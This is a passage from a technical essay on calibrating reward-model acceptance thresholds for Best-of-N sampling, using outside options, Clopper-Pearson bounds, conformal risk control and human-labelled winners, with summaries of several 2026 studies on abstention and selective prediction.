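The results also suggest that many hard prompts were left out of the calibration pool. If every test prompt had behaved like those in the pool, at most 1.0% of the 2,000 winners, or 20, should have passed the two checks. Because most prompts were easy, 1,116 passed, but the 63 false acceptances among them alone were more than three times that limit. Error in estimating such extreme thresholds could explain part of the excess, but most of it probably came from prompts that the test did not classify as hard because the reward model gave bad responses positive scores too often.

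With the threshold at zero, the two-batch method took 6.16 seconds on average, over 22% less than the 7.98 seconds for Best-of-32. The reduction in samples must have been larger. At least 13% of the runs used both batches, because 13% ended without a passing response. If 15% did, the method drew over 40% fewer samples on average than Best-of-32.

Time fell by less because a computer can generate the responses in a batch in parallel. On the same assumption, a batch of 16 took about two thirds as long as a batch of 32, so runs that needed a second batch of 16 took about a third longer than plain Best-of-32. These delays would mostly affect users with hard prompts. Jacobson and colleagues limit their method to two batches because they expect more batches to cause too much delay for live users.

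### What produced the improvement

Raising the threshold reduced false acceptances, but the experiment doesn't show that the outside option did, because every row in the comparison uses it. Best-of-32 had the same reward model and the same zero point as the other methods, and 54% of its unacceptable winners still passed. Splitting the samples into batches didn't help by itself, since false acceptances were slightly more common with two batches and a threshold of zero.

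Rho and Lee could have separated the effect of the threshold from that of the batches by applying the 0.748 threshold to plain Best-of-32. On the same samples, plain Best-of-32 would return a response no more often than the two-batch method. If any of the 32 responses scores above 0.748, the two-batch method also returns a response, after either 16 or 32 samples. Unlike plain Best-of-32, it also returns one when the best of the first 16 scores between 0.599 and 0.748 and none of the other 16 would have scored above 0.748. Plain Best-of-32 with the raised threshold would therefore be the stricter guardrail, and the reason to use batches is speed.

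A more important missing comparison is with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and a threshold fitted to a few labelled responses. The calibration formula doesn't require an outside option. A developer could pool a Bradley-Terry model's scores on prompts known to be hard, choose a baseline such as 5%, and solve

$$F(\tau_N) = 0.95^{1/N}.$$

The outside option provides a natural baseline, F(0), and a way to find hard prompts without labels. Whether it also makes the threshold more accurate depends on how much a Bradley-Terry model's scores shift from prompt to prompt.

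Kalayci and colleagues give a reason to expect large shifts. They used one reward model to score responses to 100 prompts, and rejected a single fixed threshold because the median scores differed widely between prompts. Some of those differences could reflect real differences in quality, which a threshold should take into account. Film reviews are much more alike than the prompts people send to a general assistant. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the outside option is also worth zero on every prompt, so a single cutoff on true utility works for all of them. A Bradley-Terry model with a fitted threshold might do almost as well there but much worse on varied prompts.

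The alternative that Kalayci and colleagues chose doesn't supply the missing standard. They take the 99th percentile of the scores that the language model's responses get on a prompt, call it κ, and convert a response's score v into an "acceptance rate" using the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\frac{e^{v}}{e^{v}+e^{\kappa}}.$$

This has the same form as the outside-option model for a single response, with κ in place of the rejection level. But κ comes from the language model's own output, so a response at the 99th percentile has an acceptance rate of 50% on every prompt, even if a user would reject everything the language model can produce.

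Simulated annotators also make the results difficult to apply to people. Because true rewards lie between −1 and 1 while the noise has its standard size, the noise is large compared with the differences in quality. Shown two of the worst possible continuations, a simulated annotator accepts one of them with probability

$$\frac{2e^{-1}}{1+2e^{-1}} = 42\%.$$

When shown two of the best possible continuations, the same annotator rejects both 16% of the time. If true rewards had ranged from −3 to 3, annotators would have accepted one of the two worst continuations only 9% of the time.

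Such noisy choices contain little information about whether a continuation is acceptable, so a reward model trained on 10,000 of them is likely to make large errors. Human annotators would probably reject plainly bad answers more consistently, which would give the reward model a clearer signal and leave fewer false acceptances for a raised threshold to remove. But their choices may not follow the logit model, and a reward model may give high scores to features that impress annotators without making an answer useful. The simulation can't show which effect is larger, because its annotators have no habits or blind spots for the reward model to learn.

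## Setting the threshold on human-labelled winners

Rho and Lee's threshold rises with N by a Šidák-type formula that uses only the reward model's own scores, so it can't correct for errors in those scores. A developer can instead run Best-of-N at the intended N on a fresh set of prompts and have annotators judge the winners. The developer then picks the lowest threshold at which the labels show that few enough of the passing winners are unacceptable.

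This procedure's calibration accounts for the effect of selection. If Best-of-32 favours responses that the reward model overrates, those responses appear among the judged winners and count as errors. The scores need no meaningful zero, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model is enough. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the same principle to mathematical answers. Its guarantee covers the "complete frozen pipeline", from generating candidates to selecting one, with every part fixed before the developer looks at the calibration labels.

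Selective risk is the error rate among the cases that a system answers rather than abstains on, which here is one minus precision. Conformal risk control methods use labelled examples to set a cutoff with a guaranteed limit on some error, without assuming that the scores are accurate.

### From judged winners to a bound on the error rate

These methods assume that the calibration prompts and the prompts users send later are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any calibration prompt could just as well have arrived after launch. The bound below also requires all the prompts to be independent draws from one population. A random sample of recent traffic comes close to meeting this requirement, but prompts that annotators invented for calibration do not.

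Suppose the developer fixes one threshold in advance, n winners pass it, and k of those are unacceptable. The observed error rate, k/n, could be low by luck. The Clopper-Pearson bound allows for luck by finding the highest error rate U that is still compatible with so few errors:

$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n, U) \le k\big) = \delta,$$

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong, usually 5%. With no errors, the left side is simply $(1-U)^n$. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the developer therefore needs

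$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

So the developer needs 59 passing winners with no errors among them, 93 with one error, 124 with two or 208 with five. If only 20% of winners pass, finding 59 takes about 295 prompts, though annotators only need to judge the winners that pass.

Planning for exactly 59 winners is risky, because a system with a true error rate of 2%, well within the target, would pass with no errors only 30% of the time. With 208 winners and up to five errors allowed, it would pass 76% of the time.

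The developer should also fix the number of labels beforehand. Suppose a developer who finds one error among the first 59 winners labels 34 more, hoping to reach 93 with only that one error. Under this procedure, a system with a true error rate of exactly 5% would earn a certificate 7.5% of the time instead of at most 5%. Repeated checks cause the same problem when a system tests a threshold after every batch.

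Annotator noise complicates the choice of target. Whether a response is acceptable depends on how likely annotators are to accept it, and a single verdict is one random draw from that probability. If every winner had a 90% chance of acceptance, all of them would be acceptable, but single annotators would still reject 10% of them, so no threshold could meet a 5% target. Majority verdicts from five independent annotators would reject only 0.9%, but would require five times as many labels. A developer who cares how often a user is dissatisfied may prefer single verdicts and a looser target.

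### Searching for the lowest threshold

A developer rarely knows the right threshold in advance, and trying several raises the chance that one will appear to meet the error target only by luck. The invented counts below assume 1,000 prompts, a target of 5% error and five candidate thresholds.

| Threshold | Winners that pass | Unacceptable | Observed error | Bound for one threshold fixed in advance | Bound corrected for five thresholds |
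|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 84 | 12.0% | 14.2% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 500 | 35 | 7.0% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0.0% | 4.9% | 7.4% |

The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk equally among the five candidate thresholds, so each bound holds with 99% confidence. All five bounds then hold together with at least 95% confidence, and the developer may choose any threshold whose bound meets the target. Only a threshold of 3 qualifies here, and it gives 20% coverage.

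With 101 candidate thresholds, the correction raises the number of passing winners that an error-free threshold needs from 59 to 149. The developer also has to choose the candidates before seeing the labels. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, sets them at 21 quantiles of the scores in a separate dataset.

A developer can avoid dividing the risk by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first one that fails. Each test can then use the full 5%, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the table, thresholds of 4, 3 and 2 pass and 1 fails, so the developer can use 2 and raise coverage to 30%. However, the procedure can fail at the first test if too few winners clear the strictest threshold. If only 50 had cleared a threshold of 4, the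 bound would have been 5.8% even with no errors, and the procedure would have certified nothing.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches in *I-CALM*. They mainly study how to prompt a language model to say "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong, but they also turn the model's stated confidence into an acceptance rule. Each question has one candidate answer with one confidence score, so the same rule would work for a Best-of-N winner and its reward score. They tested the rule with GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They used a fifth of the questions for calibration and the rest for checking. The table gives the results as ranges across three prompts, with the Bonferroni correction over 101 thresholds.

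| Target error | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | No answers |
| 20% | 16–25% | 13–17% |
| 30% | 43–44% | 24–25% |
| 40% | 58–61% | 34–35% |

The error rate stayed below every target, usually by several percentage points. At the 10% target, the rule rejected every answer. Zong and colleagues attribute this to the limited calibration data and the correction for many thresholds. The confidence scores may be another cause, because 13–14% of the answers accepted at even the strictest certified thresholds were wrong, and more labels won't help if no threshold can bring the error rate down to 10%.

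They also tested thresholds in order from ten different starting points, each with a tenth of the allowed risk, so that a sparse region at the strict end couldn't block the search. At the 20% target, this raised coverage from 20% to 23% with one prompt and from 25% to 27% with another. With the full I-CALM prompt, however, it certified no threshold at that target, although the Bonferroni version had certified one with 16% coverage.

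### Certifying coverage as well as error

A system can meet any error target by returning almost nothing. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) addresses this by guaranteeing three things together, with a probability chosen in advance: the error among accepted cases is below its target, the share of cases accepted is above a chosen floor, and the net benefit, after a penalty for each abstention, is at least a stated lower bound. If no candidate threshold meets the conditions, the procedure reports that and returns none.

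Bounding the error rate among accepted cases is awkward because it is a ratio, and both its parts are uncertain. Yu and Liu avoid the division. For a target of 5%, a withheld winner counts as 0, a passing winner that is unacceptable as 0.95, and a passing winner that is acceptable as −0.05. The average over all prompts is then

$$\text{coverage} \times (\text{error rate} - 0.05),$$

so if an upper bound on this average is at or below zero, the error rate is at most 5%. The method also works when errors have degrees, which would suit a developer who regards a dangerous answer as worse than a vague one.

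The certificate needs a fairly large sample. For m candidates, a coverage floor π and a failure probability δ, the number of labelled cases must be at least

$$\frac{32\,\ln(32m/\delta)}{\pi}.$$

With 101 thresholds, a floor of 20% and 95% confidence, this condition comes to about 1,770 prompts. Meeting it doesn't ensure that any threshold will qualify.

Yu and Liu tested the certificate on images, including photographs from the COCO dataset. A model labelled every pixel, and the error was the share of pixels it got wrong. They randomly split 5,000 photographs 30 times, using 4,000 for certification and 1,000 for testing. With a 10% error target and a 10% coverage floor, the procedure found a threshold in 29 splits, with median coverage of 22%, and error on the test photographs never exceeded the target. A simpler bound that does not depend on how much the errors vary certified nothing. On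 another dataset with only 1,500 certification images, fewer than the formula requires, the simpler bound did better. Certifying three quantities also gives a wider bound than certifying the error alone, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 on ImageNet.

One of their stress tests shows why the certification data must be separate from the data used to build the system and choose the candidates. When they deliberately let certification data leak into those earlier steps, the guarantee failed in 24.8% of 1,000 trials, although the permitted failure rate was 10%. For a reward model, this means annotators should judge winners for prompts that were not used in training or in choosing the candidate thresholds.

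Other guarantees with similar names are weaker. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) limit the share of all problems on which a language model submits a wrong answer. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, one of their models submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of the problems, within its target of 6.5%. But by their figures it answered only about 22% of the problems, so about a quarter of the answers a user received were wrong. Chen and Li distinguish the two rates clearly, and the one they limit may suit a developer who counts the total harm from errors, but it doesn't establish how far to trust a passing response.

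*LEC* (2025) limits the error among accepted answers and requires only exchangeability, but its guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A procedure could average 5% by producing a 2% error rate from half of all calibration sets and 8% from the other half. The Clopper-Pearson approach instead limits the chance that a developer's own calibration set leads to a threshold with an error rate above the target.

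### A good ranking with a badly placed zero

A model that already has an outside option can still need this kind of calibration. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that chooses among options supplied by the user instead of writing text. They gave it arithmetic problems with three candidate answers and a fourth option, "None". One problem was 674 + 27 − 60, which equals 641. The candidates were 642, 639 and 644, and Jev accepted 639 instead of choosing "None".

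Over 100 problems of this kind, Jev picked the right answer 99% of the time when the menu included it. When the menu didn't, Jev chose "None" only 7% of the time, even though it could tell which numbers were wrong. When Zhong and colleagues asked a separate yes-or-no question about each candidate, Jev rejected all three on 99% of the same menus.

By default, Jev rejects a menu only if "None" has the highest probability. Zhong and colleagues instead had it reject whenever the probability of "None" reached a cutoff, which they chose using 20 problems outside the test set, each with and without the right answer on the menu. On the 100 test problems, the best cutoff, 0.03, raised correct rejections from 7% to 79% and lowered accuracy from 99% to 97% when the right answer was present. The default rule was far too lenient, since a 0.03 probability of "None" implies odds of 32 to 1 in favour of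 accepting some answer.

A third format, in which Jev chose "true" or "false" for each candidate, separates ranking from the zero more directly. Jev scored a correct candidate above an incorrect one in 98.5% of comparisons. Yet with a cutoff of 0.5, it judged all three candidates correctly on only 27% of the menus without a right answer. Using a few labelled problems to raise the cutoff to 0.74 increased this to 90%, correcting most of the errors caused by the misplaced zero.

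The repair didn't transfer automatically between tasks, because the best cutoff for "None" was 0.03 for arithmetic and purchase totals but 0.13 for calculations with times. Accuracy on menus that included the right answer also fell more for purchase totals, from 94% to 86%. The cutoffs don't guarantee any particular error rate, since Zhong and colleagues chose them for the best balance between menus with and without the right answer. If half of all menus lacked the right answer, the arithmetic cutoff would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from about half to about four fifths, which leaves the error rate far above 5%.

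The experiment shows that a model given the option to reject everything won't necessarily use it at the right point. This is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on annotators' rejections, because Jev isn't one, and because acceptability is a matter of judgment, whereas a sum has one right answer.

### What a guarantee averaged over prompts leaves out

*ShiftGuard* states that its guarantee applies to a rate in the population, not to individual images. The same is true of a threshold set on judged winners. Suppose 95% of passing winners come from ordinary prompts and have a 2% error rate, while 5% come from hard prompts and have a 60% error rate. The overall error rate is 4.9%, so with enough labels the threshold would qualify for a 5% certificate. Yet most of the responses that pass for hard prompts would be unacceptable. Per-prompt calibration would protect users with hard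 prompts, but the certificate doesn't require it.

A developer can certify groups of prompts separately. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) does this with a correction for the number of groups, and measures how far the error rate exceeds the target in the worst group. With ten groups and one threshold for each, the correction raises the minimum from 59 to 104 error-free winners per group, or 1,040 in total. If hard prompts supply only 5% of passing winners, a random sample of traffic would need about 2,080 passing winners to include 104 from hard prompts. Collecting extra hard prompts and calibrating on them separately would require fewer labels, but the developer would have to recognise such prompts before answering them. Errors on prompts that are hard for unanticipated reasons would still be averaged with those on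 easier prompts, and could go unnoticed.

The certificate also applies to only one value of N, because precision can fall as N grows. A developer who also wants to choose N can treat each combination of N and threshold as a candidate. The developer can draw 32 responses to each prompt and find the Best-of-8 winner among the first eight. Five values of N and 20 thresholds give 100 combinations, and the minimum number of error-free winners is again 149.

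Changing the language model, the reward model or the mix of prompts also voids the guarantee. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calibrated an answer-selection method on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. Its confidence scores ranked answers better on the new questions, but the system did worse than if it had never answered, because the penalties for errors outweighed the gains from correct answers. Recalibrating needn't take much work. Chen and Li adapt their cutoff to a new domain with a few hundred labelled problems and no retraining.

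When conditions keep changing, a system can adjust its threshold as it runs. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, do this with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users give to returned answers. Each verdict applies to every threshold below the answer's score, since all of them would have returned the same answer. Lee, Jung and Park prove that the number of errors beyond the allowed share grows no faster than the square root of the number of requests, even if the prompts shift adversarially. The excess therefore shrinks toward zero as a fraction of requests, but users are still exposed to the errors the system makes while it adapts.

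### What the outside option still adds

Even if labelled winners can set a threshold for any scoring function, the reward model still needs a zero to maintain coverage. Calibration on winners protects users from a poor scoring function by returning fewer responses, and returns none if the function is very poor.

Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with winners that are acceptable 98% of the time, and half are hard, with winners that are acceptable 60% of the time. If scores were comparable across prompts, the easy winners would score above the hard ones, and the developer could return only the easy winners, for 50% coverage and a 2% error rate. Now suppose that each prompt's scores are shifted by an arbitrary amount, as Bradley-Terry training permits, and that the shifts are large enough to mix the two groups completely. Every threshold would then pass equal shares of easy and hard winners,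 with an error rate of 21%, so a developer calibrating for a 5% error rate would return no winners at all. Real Bradley-Terry scores are unlikely to be this bad, because the network may learn some differences in quality between prompts even though its training loss doesn't require it to.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a fixed value to abstaining, such as the value of passing a question to a person, and have the language model stop whenever its chance of success falls below that value. Similarly, if a finished response is worth 1 when acceptable and 0 otherwise, the best rule is to return it when its probability of being acceptable exceeds the value of the fallback. Because this rule uses the same cutoff on every prompt, it needs a score that is comparable across prompts.

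In their experiments, a small network estimated the chance of success from the language model's internal activations. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult maths problems, the language model Phi-3 answered 16% correctly without abstaining. When it abstained 90% of the time, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. Some of this gain came from deciding partway through an answer whether to abstain, so the result doesn't isolate the value of a comparable score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* offers a cleaner comparison because it applied different selection methods to the same candidate answers. Its learned selector answered more questions than the alternative and had a lower error rate among the answers it gave.

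With an outside option, annotators learn to reject menus under a clear instruction. They can also apply that standard to winners, and the developer can use their verdicts directly for calibration. The rejections already collected for training can't be used for this, because they concern pairs of ordinary responses, and calibration needs verdicts on single winners from new prompts.

Human-labelled winners could also be used to compare the outside-option model with a Bradley-Terry model, which Rho and Lee's experiment did not do. A developer would train both models on the same pairs of responses and calibrate them to the same error target on the same new prompts. The difference in coverage would then measure what the rejections had added.
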